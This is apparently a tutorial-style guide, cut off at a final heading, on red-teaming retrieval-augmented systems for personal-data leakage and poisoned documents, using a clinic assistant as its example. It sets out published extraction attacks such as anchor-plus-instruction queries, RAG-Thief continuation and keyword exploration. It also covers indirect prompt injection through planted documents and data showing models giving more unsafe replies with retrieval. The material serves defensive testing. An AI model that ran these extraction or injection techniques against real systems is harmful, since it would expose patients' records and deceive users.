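# Red-teaming retrieval-augmented systems for personal-data leakage and poisoned documents

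## How a retrieval-augmented system works and what the two tests look for

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a language model answer from documents outside its training data. When someone asks a question, software searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages on the same subject and adds them to the model's prompt alongside the question. Organisations use RAG systems for customer support, internal knowledge bases and medical records because the model can draw on private or recent material without being retrained.

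The drawback is that anything in the corpus can end up in a reply. Red-teaming is one way to find out what does. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". NTIA's *Glossary of Terms*, from the US telecommunications agency, adds that the testers usually adopt adversarial methods, meaning they act like attackers. For a RAG system, that means two tests. In an extraction test, they try to draw personal data out of the corpus through ordinary queries. In a poisoning test, they plant a harmful document and track how far it gets.

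### From file to index

Suppose a company wants an assistant for personnel questions. Ingestion, the process of turning files into an index, starts when a program collects copies of files from a shared drive, a mailbox or a website. A parser turns each file, such as a PDF of the leave policy, into plain text. Another program cuts the text into chunks, often a paragraph each, because a whole handbook is too long to give the model for every question. An embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a database stores the embedding alongside the text.

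*SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on RAG privacy, treats all these steps as a single indexing stage. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) separates them, which is more useful for security because outsiders can supply documents only at collection. The later steps run inside the company, on the documents already collected. Of the 38 attacks in the paper's catalogue, 12 start with an ingested document.

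### From question to reply

Serving is the process of turning a question into a reply. Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave they get. The system should first check which documents this employee may read, so that it searches only those. The embedding model also converts the question into numbers, and a retriever compares them with the stored embeddings and picks the k highest-scoring chunks (the top-k).

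The usual score is cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the lists' matching entries. The bottom is the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the question's embedding is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

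| Chunk | Embedding | q · d | Product of lengths | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave policy | (4, 3) | 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0.96 |
| Sick pay rules | (12, 5) | 56 | 5 × 13 = 65 | 0.86 |
| Printer instructions | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 0 |

With k = 2, the system passes on the leave policy and the sick pay rules but not the printer instructions. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) writes this step for a corpus of N documents as R(q, D) = Top_k({σ(E(q), E(D_i))}), where E is the embedding model and σ is the similarity score.

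The score doesn't reflect whether a document is true or whether the user is allowed to read it. A forged leave policy at (4, 3) scores the same as the genuine one, and so does a manager's private note about a colleague's parental leave if its embedding is also at (4, 3). The poisoning test uses documents like the forged policy, and the leakage test looks for private ones like the note.

Many systems then apply a reranker, a second model that processes the question and each retrieved chunk together and reorders the chunks. Reranking is slower than comparing embeddings but usually measures relevance more accurately. The system then joins the operator's instructions, the chunks it has kept and the question into one prompt. The model generates a reply, any filters check it, and the server sends it back.

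*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into eight steps and identifies two as exposed. An attacker can corrupt the corpus at the step that turns documents into stored embeddings, and the reply produced in the last step can repeat retrieved text word for word. Nouyep and colleagues would add prompt assembly, because it puts retrieved chunks in the same text as the operator's instructions, and the model may obey instructions hidden in a chunk (indirect prompt injection).

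### What counts as personal data

The legal definition of personal data covers much more than a name with a phone number. In the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Article 4 Definitions* defines it as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". This includes information about people who can be identified only indirectly, for example through location data or details of their health or economic situation. The EU is revising its digital rules, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states had agreed to keep this definition in their negotiating position.

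The word "indirectly" matters to a tester because fields that are harmless alone can identify a person when combined. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, examined a list of 54,805 voters. Two genders, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates allow 365,000 combinations, so two voters seldom share one. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports that ZIP code, gender and date of birth probably single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of 248 million people. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got a lower figure of 63%.

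Matching such details to a name used to take a patient investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers from summaries of their posts, and gave the summaries to a language-model agent with web search. The agent named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars a profile. As the researchers point out, people who link their LinkedIn page are easier to find than most pseudonymous users, so 67% is too high for the general case. Still, a reply that withholds an employee's name but gives their job title, office and date of sick leave may well identify them, and an extraction test that counts only names and phone numbers will miss that leak.

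### Two attackers with very little access

The extraction test assumes a user who can only send queries and read replies, and who cannot see the index, the assembled prompt or the model's parameters. Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers into four types by their access to the system's internals and their prior knowledge of its data. A user with neither is the weakest type. The test is therefore conservative, because any records this user can extract could also be extracted by someone better placed, such as an employee who already knows half the files.

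Some of these users want one person's record, while others want to extract as much of the corpus as they can through queries. Either attack succeeds when a reply reveals personal data from the corpus that the user has no right to see. Testers add synthetic entries with unique markers, called planted records, to the corpus so that leaks are easy to recognise.

An attacker can also succeed by learning only that a document exists. Arzanipour and colleagues define this attack as a game. A coin toss decides whether a given document is in the corpus. The attacker submits a query, sees the reply, and guesses whether the document is there. The system protects the document if no attacker can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. This matters most when a document's presence is sensitive. For example, confirming that a clinic's corpus holds a file on a named patient discloses something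 about that patient, even if the system reveals none of the file's text.

The poisoning test assumes an attacker who can get a document ingested but cannot alter the model, the settings or anyone else's documents. An outsider might send in a CV or edit a public web page that the system collects, while an insider might save a file to the shared drive. The attacker wants to change the answers that other people get, either through false content, such as a wrong account number in payment instructions, or through hidden instructions to the model. The victim is a user who asks an innocent question and trusts the answer.

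A poisoned document succeeds only if it survives parsing, one of its chunks reaches the top-k for the target question, and the reply shows the result the attacker intended. The attack success rate is the share of target questions for which all three happen. A tester should also record where each failure occurred, because if the retriever never returned the document, the test doesn't show how the model would have handled it.

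### Leaking the corpus and reciting training data

Language models sometimes recite passages from their training data. A RAG system leaks through a different mechanism and needs a different remedy.

A phone number that a model memorised in training is stored only indirectly in its parameters. Nobody can look it up there, so an attacker has to get the model to reproduce it, and removing it means changing the model. By contrast, when the system retrieves a phone number from the corpus, it puts the number in the prompt as plain text, and the model only has to copy it. The DSK, the conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes RAG in its October 2025 guidance as a way to provide access to information that was never in the model's training data. An operator can therefore face a serious leak even if the model memorised nothing.

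The operator has two controls over records in the corpus that don't exist for data stored in the model's parameters. The operator can delete a record, and once every copy is gone the system can't retrieve it. The operator can also withhold a record from some users by checking permissions before the search.

A retrieval-augmented system is meant to use the text it retrieves, so a blanket rule against copying won't work. A personnel assistant that never repeated anything from the personnel files would be useless. But the same sentence can be the right answer for one employee and a leak if another sees it. Before testing starts, somebody has to write down who may see what, or testers can't tell whether a reply is a failure.

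### Why a safe model does not make a safe system

A model that passed its developer's safety tests may not be as safe once a company adds retrieval. The best-known evidence is from a Bloomberg team. Their April 2025 paper, *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without retrieval. The corpus was English Wikipedia, split into about 20 million paragraphs. The retriever matched words instead of using embeddings and supplied five paragraphs per question. Another model classified each reply as safe or unsafe.

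Eight of the eleven models became markedly less safe with retrieval. Llama-3-8B, which had answered almost none of the questions unsafely, went from 0.3% unsafe replies to 9.2%. Bad documents explain only part of this, because 94.7% of the retrieved sets contained no harmful answer. The team split the results accordingly:

| Model | Unsafe replies, no documents | With safe documents | With unsafe documents |
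|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |

Unsafe replies were far more likely when the system retrieved unsafe documents, but such documents were so rare that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe replies came after it retrieved safe ones. In one case the model turned a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others it filled gaps from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly covers questions without documents, doesn't carry over to summarising sources. Gemma-7B was an exception, but it was safe largely because it did the task poorly. It also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved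 text.

Later work disputes how much harm safe documents do by themselves. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five small open models hand-picked documents, so the retriever's quality couldn't affect the results. Every model gave the most unsafe replies when a document contained the harmful answer. When documents were only on the same topic, three models gave unsafe replies at roughly the same rate as without documents or less often, one did so slightly more often, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse. Irrelevant documents produced the safest behaviour of all, so a longer prompt isn't enough to cause the problem.

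Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found a larger effect in eight models that fetched web pages. Even pages arguing against the harmful act raised harmful compliance by 25% on average. With the same pages, average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44 on a five-point scale when the models fetched the page one turn before receiving the harmful request.

The size of the effect therefore depends on the model, the documents and how the system combines them. The 2025 percentages come from models that are now old, so they should not be applied to current ones. A safety score for the model alone has remained a poor predictor of how safe the system built on it will be, although An and colleagues found that the safest models without retrieval were mostly the safest with it. None of these experiments measured leakage of personal data. They give a reason to doubt that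 a model's refusals will protect the corpus, and an extraction test can check whether they do.

### Red-teaming, quality evaluation and audit

A quality evaluation measures how well the system does its normal work. An and colleagues ran a small one alongside their safety tests, using 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved text. Llama-3-8B answered 65.2% correctly and refused 1.1%. These figures are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show the jump in unsafe replies. An average over typical questions can't show what happens when someone deliberately looks for the bad ones, as a red team does.

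A red team has to test the complete system. An and colleagues also tried attack prompts that had worked on Llama-3-8B alone with retrieval switched on, and most of them failed. A red team that had tested only the model would have reported weaknesses that retrieval removed and missed the ones it introduced.

A compliance audit compares an organisation's arrangements with a set of requirements. For a personnel assistant, it would check whether the company has a legal basis for putting sickness records in the corpus, how long it keeps them and who approved the access rules. A company could pass the audit with a system that reveals those records to anyone who phrases a question the right way, or withstand a month of skilled attacks without a leak while having no lawful reason to hold the records. CISA's *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency, therefore treats red-teaming as one part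 of a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from a Georgetown University research centre, warns regulators that a rule requiring "red-teaming" without defining it lets companies decide what they have to do.

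## Setting up the exercise: permission, test data, logging and number of trials

CSET's warning applies inside a company too. If nobody writes down what an exercise will cover, almost any result can pass for a good one.

Suppose a clinic with two branches, North and South, runs a support assistant. Patients use it on the public website, without logging in, to ask about opening hours, fees and how to prepare for a blood test. Staff log in to the same assistant to look up appointments and referral letters. The corpus holds 5,000 documents. Website visitors may not read any patient records, and staff may read only the records of their own branch. The clinic's testers will add 200 fictional patient records.

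### Permission and scope

Testers first need written authorisation, signed by someone responsible for both the system and the data. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a security-training company, notes that manipulating someone else's assistant can be a crime under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act or the UK Computer Misuse Act. This applies even if the assistant is open to anyone. If the clinic rents its model or database from another company, that company's terms must also permit the test.

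The authorisation should name the systems, the user accounts, the dates and a person to call if something goes wrong. It also needs a spending limit, because thousands of long queries to a commercial model can produce a large bill. For the poisoning test, it should list the folders and mailboxes where the testers may put documents. HackerDNA advises planting text only in content the tester controls. Suppose the clinic's assistant collects pages from a public health wiki. Editing the real wiki would expose other readers to the false text, so the testers should set up a copy of the page and point the collector at the copy.

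### How much the testers can see

The clinic can give its testers three levels of access. A tester acting as an outside user has only the public website. A tester acting as an employee has a receptionist's login at the North branch. A tester with a full view can also read the index, the retrieved chunks, the assembled prompt and the reply before any filter changes it.

Attacks by an outside user give the most realistic results but reveal little about what caused them. If the assistant refuses to discuss a patient, the tester can't tell whether the permission check worked or the retriever happened to return something else. Of the three kinds of access, only the employee login tests the boundary between the branches as a real insider would encounter it. A full view lets testers see the prompt, which no patient ever will, but this advantage partly makes up for having only a few days when attackers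 can take as long as they like.

The clinic should use all three. One person sends queries as an outside user or employee while a colleague who can see the whole system records what happens inside it. If the colleague starts suggesting queries based on the index, the team should log those runs separately, because they simulate a better-informed attacker.

Poisoning tests require more access than a chat window provides. Respan (2026), a vendor of AI testing software, recommends sorting tests by the access they require, so that nobody mistakes an inconclusive result for a pass. Testers who can't see the ingestion path may spend a week asking about a document that the parser had already rejected.

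### A staging copy and a stop rule

The team should attack a staging copy, a separate installation that patients and staff don't use. A poisoned document in the live system could give a real patient the wrong advice.

The copy is only useful if it behaves like the original, so it needs the production parser, chunker, embedding model, index settings, reranker, filters and model version. Any of these might stop an attack or let it through. Permissions are the easiest part to get wrong. Developers often run a test installation under one administrator account, which would let the North receptionist read everything.

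The size of the copy also affects the results. If it held only 500 documents, a planted chunk would compete with a tenth as many chunks for a place in the top-k, and both tests would look more successful than they should. The clinic therefore copies all 5,000 documents but replaces the patients' details with invented ones.

That replacement will miss something, such as a name in a scanned letter, so the team needs a stop rule before the first query. If a reply contains personal data that isn't on the list of invented details, the tester stops that line of questioning, notes the time and run number, and calls the clinic's data protection officer. The officer, not the tester, checks whether the person exists. Sending another query to see how bad the leak is may expose another real patient. HackerDNA's general advice is also to stop at proof of impact and never keep or share what comes back.

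### Building the planted records

A planted record should look like the clinic's ordinary documents. The testers invent a patient and write a referral letter, an appointment list or an email about them. The records should differ in the ways that might affect leakage:

| What varies | Versions | Records of each |
|---|---|---|
| Branch whose staff may read it | North, South | 100 |
| Most sensitive detail | Home address, appointment, unpaid bill, diagnosis | 50 |
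| Position in the document | Opening paragraph, middle of a long letter, table row, quoted email, page footer | 40 |

This gives 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 combinations, with five records in each. Using every combination lets the testers separate the effect of the type of data from the effect of its position. If every diagnosis were in the middle of a long letter and every address in an opening paragraph, a higher leak rate for addresses could mean either that the model was withholding diagnoses or that the retriever was missing the middle of letters. Five records are too few to compare single combinations, but the testers can compare the 100 North records with the 100 South ones.

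Each record also needs a marker, such as a randomly drawn eight-digit patient number, because language models easily invent plausible patients. Without one, a reply about a Maria with diabetes could be a leak or fiction. With 200 planted records and 100 million possible numbers, a number the model makes up has a 1 in 500,000 chance of matching a planted record. A match is therefore almost certainly a real leak, unless the tester typed the number into the query, in which case the model may only be repeating it.

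The testers spread several distinctive details through each test record, such as an unusual invented surname, a street that doesn't exist and an odd appointment time, and keep the full list outside the corpus. A patient number alone isn't enough, because a chunker may split a letter so that the number is in the first chunk and the diagnosis is in the second. The diagnosis can then leak without a marker.

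Searching for markers can also miss leaks, because the model might translate the diagnosis or describe the patient without naming them. A marker in a reply doesn't always mean the attack succeeded. In a poisoning test, the model may quote a planted instruction while explaining that it won't follow it. A program can search every reply for the markers, but a person has to read the hits and a random sample of the replies that had none.

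### Logging each stage

A small experiment shows why checking only the final reply is not enough. Eric (2026) used two invented documents in *RAG 架構的攻擊面全解*, a Chinese-language tutorial on attacks against RAG systems. One was a refund policy with a 30-day limit. The other contained the same search words, along with a hostile instruction, a marker and a fake secret. The retriever ranked documents by counting shared words, so the genuine policy always came first and the hostile document second.

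Eric ran three set-ups five times each and checked where the marker turned up:

| Set-up | In the corpus | In the retrieved chunks | In the prompt | Model obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine policy only | No | No | No | 0 of 5 |
| Both documents, k = 1 | Yes | No | No | 0 of 5 |
| Both documents, k = 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 of 5 |

The model faced the attack in only five runs. With k = 1, the retriever left the hostile document out, though a slightly different question or a larger k could have let it in. Someone who read only the replies would have counted 15 safe results and might have credited the model with all of them.

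Eric divides the path from source to output into seven stages and lists evidence to keep at each. Applied to the clinic, the log looks like this:

| Stage | What the team records | Likely cause if the marker disappears here |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Source, uploader, file version | The collector skipped or rejected the file |
| Parsing and chunking | Original file, parser version, text of each chunk | The parser dropped the text, or the chunker split the marker |
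| Indexing | Index version, permission labels on each chunk | The chunk never entered the index |
| Retrieval | Query, scores, candidates before and after the permission check | Other chunks scored higher, or the permission check worked |
| Reranking and prompt assembly | Final order, length, complete prompt | The reranker dropped the chunk, or the prompt had no room |
| Generation | Model version, settings, unfiltered reply | The model ignored or refused it |
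| Filtering and delivery | Filter decisions, everything the server sent | A filter removed it |

One run number should link all seven entries. The permission labels and the two candidate lists need particular care. If a South record is missing from a North receptionist's results, the lists show whether the permission check removed it or it scored too low to appear. If it scored too low, the boundary remains untested.

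These logs are a privacy risk because a complete prompt includes a full copy of the retrieved records. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), a law firm's summary of European guidance, lists minimal logging as a protective measure, but testers need complete logs. The team can resolve most of this conflict by logging everything only in the staging copy, restricting who can read the logs, and setting a date to delete them.

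### How many trials are enough

A trial is one attempt in a fresh session, and it succeeds if the reply contains a planted detail that the user is not allowed to see. Even if none of n trials succeeds, the true success rate could still be above zero, so the team has to work out how high it could be.

If each trial independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. When all n trials do fail, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability equals 5%. With any higher p, the probability of seeing no successes would be below 5%.

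(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

| Clean trials | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Eric's model disobeyed the hostile document in all five trials, which is compatible with an attack success rate as high as 45%. After 60 clean trials, the clinic can rule out rates above about 5%. Claiming a rate below 1% takes 300 clean trials. If the team splits 60 trials evenly between the website, a North login and a South login, each gets only 20, and a clean result for each rules out only rates above 14%. One successful attack in 60 trials raises the overall upper bound to nearly 8%.

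The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of the same question often aren't. Eric used one question and one hostile document throughout, changing only the random seed, so even the 45% applies only to that attack on that model. Suppose the clinic asks six questions ten times each. If the model always answers a given question the same way, the team has six independent results rather than 60, and the bound is 39%. Sixty different questions about different patients are far more informative than repeats, although a few repeats help to show how much the replies vary.

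The team should fix the number of trials before it starts and count every run. Eric ran the official batch once and didn't change the attack text, matching rules or seeds in response to the replies. A team that discards inconvenient runs, or keeps rewriting its scoring rule until the result looks clean, can't use the formula.

#### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

Attackers can repeat an attack that has a 5% chance of working on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 51% chance of at least one success after 14 attempts and a 95% chance after 60. At a clinic, one leaked diagnosis may do serious harm.

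A worse problem is that the bound covers only the kinds of attack the team sampled. Someone who reads each refusal and changes the next question may find a phrasing that works every time and that none of the 60 trials resembled. More trials of the old kind would lower the bound without making the system any safer against the new phrasing.

The clinic therefore needs two kinds of testing. A fixed set of trials gives a percentage and allows a fair comparison after a repair. In separate sessions, skilled testers adapt their attacks freely, and the team reports the effort and the outcome, such as two people with a full view spending 40 hours and finding no leak. That result can't be converted into a probability, but the testing is closer to what an attacker would do.

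### What the tools automate

Three open-source tools can do much of the repetitive work. None of them can decide who may read which patient's file.

Promptfoo comes closest to the clinic's needs. *How to red team RAG applications* describes how the tool generates questions designed to extract personal data and checks whether the system respects user roles. Testers can add their own policy in plain language, such as the rule about North and South records. They can also test retrieval alone, test generation alone with fixed documents, or connect the whole system and return the retrieved documents with each reply, which supplies part of the log. A general check for personal data may flag invented patients as well as real ones, so the team should still compare replies with its list of markers.

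For poisoning, Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* describes a command that produces altered copies of documents, each with an intended result. The tester has to load the copies into the index, and a later scan checks the replies for those results. The command sends the complete contents of each document and the tester's account email to a remote service, so nobody should run it on a real referral letter. It can't run locally, and it stops with an error if the user turns off remote generation.

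Microsoft's *PyRIT* is better suited to the adaptive sessions. It includes multi-turn attacks such as Crescendo, which starts with harmless questions and escalates. It also has ready-made scenarios for data leakage and a graphical interface for people who want to lead the attack themselves. An attack combines a target, converters that rewrite the prompts, and scorers that evaluate the replies. Some scenarios don't fit this structure, and Microsoft tells contributors to work out the necessary changes with the maintainers. The clinic would still have to connect its own logins and write a scorer for its markers.

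garak is a scanner that needs less attention. It runs its collection of attacks, called probes, without supervision and picks suitable detectors for the replies. As garak's *Our Features* makes clear, it concentrates on weaknesses of language models, such as jailbreaks and replayed text, more than on application security in general. That makes it a cheap first check whenever the clinic changes its model. A clean scan says little about whether a receptionist can read the other branch's records.

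### What OWASP and the data protection authorities expect

OWASP (2026), a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, has updated its Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. Auditors and large customers often treat the list as a baseline, even though it isn't law, so labeling findings with its categories makes them easier to use.

The list includes prompt injection (LLM01), data and model poisoning (LLM05), and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (LLM09). A single attack can involve all three, and Eric separates them by where the failure happens. Getting a harmful file into the clinic's corpus falls under LLM05, and an instruction that reaches the model when the assistant retrieves the file falls under LLM01. LLM09 covers failures of similarity search itself, including a search that returns the South branch's records to North, which can happen without any malicious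 text. When personal data reaches the wrong reader, the finding also belongs under sensitive information disclosure (LLM02).

The labels should include the edition year, because LLM08 was the vector entry in the 2025 edition and now means the exposure of hidden instructions and other context.

The main change for testers in the 2026 edition is OWASP's starting assumption that there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection, as the security-testing firm Citadelo explains in its summary, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Citadelo advises mapping every route by which untrusted content reaches the model, including RAG documents, and working out the worst result if that content held malicious instructions. A test should therefore continue after an injection succeeds. If a hostile letter can redirect the clinic's assistant, the testers still need to find out whether the assistant can then retrieve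 records from the other branch.

For LLM09, HackerDNA would start by testing for leakage between customers who share an index, which in this case means between branches. The testers should compare the returned text and also the result counts, scores and response times, which can reveal that a patient's file exists even when the assistant returns nothing from it.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. Respan reports that OWASP gave the community's vote three quarters of the weight and 6,639 classified incidents one quarter. By incident count alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The low count may mean that good defences keep successful attacks out of the public databases, as the project's leaders think, or that victims don't notice or don't report the attacks. A clinic should choose its tests by what its own system exposes. Respan suggests naming the feature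 that makes each risk reachable and labelling anything the team didn't test as untested.

DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from data protection authorities, discusses role-based access and the separation of different groups' data, both in the vector database and in the original documents. The clinic can test these controls by asking the same question from the website, a North login and a South login and comparing the retrieval results. It should also try to open the source files directly, because the link beneath an answer may work for everyone even if the index is well protected.

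DSK also wants staff to have the correct role before they send a query. A receptionist who has just moved from North to South makes a good test case, because old permissions tend to remain active. Personal data that the system doesn't need should be removed before the text is split into chunks. The team can check this without an attack by searching the parsed text for names.

The authorities advise against using documents from unknown or untrustworthy sources because of the risk of poisoning. They add that web search will regularly fail their requirements for external data, which include checks on accuracy and lawful use. The clinic's testers should therefore list who can write to each source before deciding where to plant anything. DSK lists two attacks that operators must take into account: data poisoning and membership inference, which is the attempt to learn whether a particular record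 is in the corpus. It does not prescribe a test procedure, number of trials or acceptable leakage rate, so the clinic has to set these itself and be ready to justify them.

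## Extracting personal data through queries

Once the records are planted, the clinic's testers can try to extract them through the assistant. The retriever must fetch a patient's record, and the model must repeat it. Earlier attacks on language models only had to make the model repeat text, because they targeted either memorised training data, which involves no retriever, or an assistant's standing instructions, which are the same for every question. In *The Good and The Bad*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore built queries that both direct the retriever to a record and get the model to repeat it.

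### The two parts of a query

An extraction query starts with an anchor query, which is text on the subject the attacker wants and determines what the retriever returns. It ends with an extraction instruction for the model to reproduce the retrieved text. In an attack on a clinic's system, the anchor might be a sentence about knee surgery, and the instruction might be a request to copy out the source text.

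The system receives both as one string. If a is the anchor, c is the instruction and ⊕ means joining texts together, then

reply = M(R(a ⊕ c, D) ⊕ a ⊕ c)

where R retrieves chunks from the corpus D and M is the model. The instruction appears twice because the system embeds it along with the anchor, so its wording also affects retrieval. Zeng and colleagues compared four versions, from no instruction at all to a long one. The long one brought back fewer distinct chunks, possibly because it took up so much of each query that the embeddings became alike. With no instruction, the retriever found a wider range of chunks but the model copied little. An instruction of middling length worked best.

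Suppose a tester on the public website sends the knee surgery query and k is 3. The retriever returns the clinic's advice page on knee operations and two referral letters, which a working permission check would have removed. The model copies the advice page and half of one letter. The tester's program splits the reply into passages, discards any it already has, saves the rest and searches them for planted markers. It then needs a new anchor, because another question about knee surgery would mostly return the same three chunks. The copied half of the letter mentions a physiotherapist and a blood thinner, and either might lead to other patients.

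### How attacks choose the next anchor

The simplest method is to write every anchor in advance. Zeng and colleagues used 250 random passages from the web as anchors, retrieving two documents per query (k = 2), and tested them on company emails and on conversations between doctors and patients. With GPT-3.5 and the emails, the queries retrieved 452 distinct emails out of a possible 500. Only 116 queries made the model repeat at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly, and these produced 122 distinct excerpts. The attack therefore lost more at the copying step than at retrieval.

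In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sent 230 old trivia questions to systems holding 1,165 Wikipedia articles newer than the models. They measured how closely each reply matched the retrieved text using ROUGE-L, which scores how many words two texts share in the same order, with 100 for a perfect copy. Ten open models scored between 46 and 99. Training models to follow instructions made them easier to exploit, as these models scored 66 points higher on average than versions without that training.

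The same team attacked customised versions of ChatGPT in March 2024. With 100 queries they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book (about 32,000 words) and 3% of a 1,569,000-word collection (about 47,000 words). For a clinic with a large corpus, a low percentage can still mean that a lot of text has leaked.

#### Continuing from stolen text

*RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses each stolen chunk to write the next query, which an attack with a fixed list of queries can't do. Many systems let neighbouring chunks overlap by a few sentences to avoid splitting a thought between them. The last lines of one chunk are then also the first lines of the next, so a query containing them works well for retrieving it. Where chunks don't overlap, a small model writes five guesses at what comes after the stolen passage and five at what came before. Even a wrong guess works if it resembles the neighbouring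 chunk enough for the retriever to find it.

RAG-Thief recovered 51–79% of the chunks in 200 queries, compared with 8–35% for Qi and colleagues' method. It did best on a novel, whose text is continuous, and worse on emails and medical conversations. A long referral letter is therefore probably more exposed than a list of unrelated appointments. However, the percentages make the attack look stronger than it is, because each corpus had only 100 chunks. With three chunks returned per query (k = 3), 200 queries can return 600 chunks, six times the size of the corpus.

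#### Exploring by keyword

Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues (2024), in *Pirates of the RAG*, describe an attack that runs on a home computer and uses scored keywords as anchors. The program starts from one common word. For each query, it draws three keywords at random, favouring high scores, and has a small model write a text around them. It adds keywords from newly stolen chunks to its list at the highest current score. When a query retrieves something the program already has, the keywords connected to it lose points. The attack ends when every score reaches zero.

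Each of the three target systems held 1,000 chunks. Di Maio and colleagues also ran the Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack (DGEA), which Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published in 2024. DGEA searches the embedding space directly, adjusting a query until its embedding is as far as possible from those of the stolen chunks. It also ensures that adding the extraction instruction doesn't move the embedding back toward them.

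| Target system | Pirates, 300 attacks | Pirates, until it stopped | DGEA, embedding model known | DGEA, embedding model unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 56.2% | 95.8% (4,305 attacks) | 37.6% | 25.1% |
| Educational | 20.1% | 78.8% (9,805 attacks) | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Chemistry research | 27.4% | 88.8% (8,155 attacks) | 26.0% | 8.9% |

The percentages show how much of the corpus leaked. One Pirates attack could take up to four queries, because the program tried four extraction instructions in turn, so an attacker would have to send a great many queries to get the results in the middle column. A test that stopped at 300 would have missed most of what the method could extract.

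The original version of DGEA requires the attacker to know the target's embedding model, which an outsider normally doesn't. A version without that knowledge did much worse, but Di Maio and colleagues also changed the language model in that version, so the missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. An outsider may also be able to identify the embedding model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes probing queries that retrieve different chunks under different embedding models. In AnythingLLM, a ready-made RAG application, the differences were large enough to tell candidate models apart, even with a reranker. The attacker had to see the retrieved chunks, which would be visible in an assistant that prints source excerpts under its answers.

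The newest search of this kind, presented in *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026), attacks systems that return images, such as similar scans for a radiologist to compare. The program blends the attacker's own image with one the system has already returned, which moves the embedding towards unexplored images. It also writes the extraction instruction into the image, where text-only filters won't detect it. One run of 2,500 queries reconstructed up to 611 distinct radiology images. The clinic needs this test only if its assistant accepts and returns images.

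#### Asking natural questions

*Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes IKEA, an attack that sends questions a normal user might ask, such as how doctors diagnose a genetic disorder, and collects the answers, without the extraction instruction used in earlier attacks. It avoids subjects that previously led to refusals or irrelevant replies. After a good answer, it looks for a new concept close to the answer but as far as possible from the question. The attacker must know the system's general topic or infer it by comparing the system's answers with those of a model that has no corpus.

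Over 256 queries on medical conversations, the IKEA attack extracted 87% of the distinct documents that the queries could have returned, against 19–41% for three earlier attacks. The replies it obtained shared much less wording with the original documents than the replies to the earlier attacks did. Input filters that completely stopped the three earlier attacks had almost no effect on IKEA.

This finding is serious for a company that sells access to its corpus, because someone could build a rival product from the answers, but it is weaker evidence about privacy. Wang and colleagues' 92% success rate is the share of queries that were answered rather than refused or blocked, and a medical assistant is meant to answer medical questions. They did not measure how much personal data the answers contained. Ordinary questions can still expose patients. Arzanipour and colleagues give the example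 of someone who asks about the side effects of radiation therapy and receives identifiable details from another patient's file. The clinic should therefore run every extraction test a second time without the instruction.

The attacks published in 2024 were tested on models that are now old, and their extraction rates can't be ranked against each other because corpus sizes and query budgets differed so much. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) therefore reran such attacks under standard settings. The 2024 methods for choosing anchors have lasted.

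### Going after personal data

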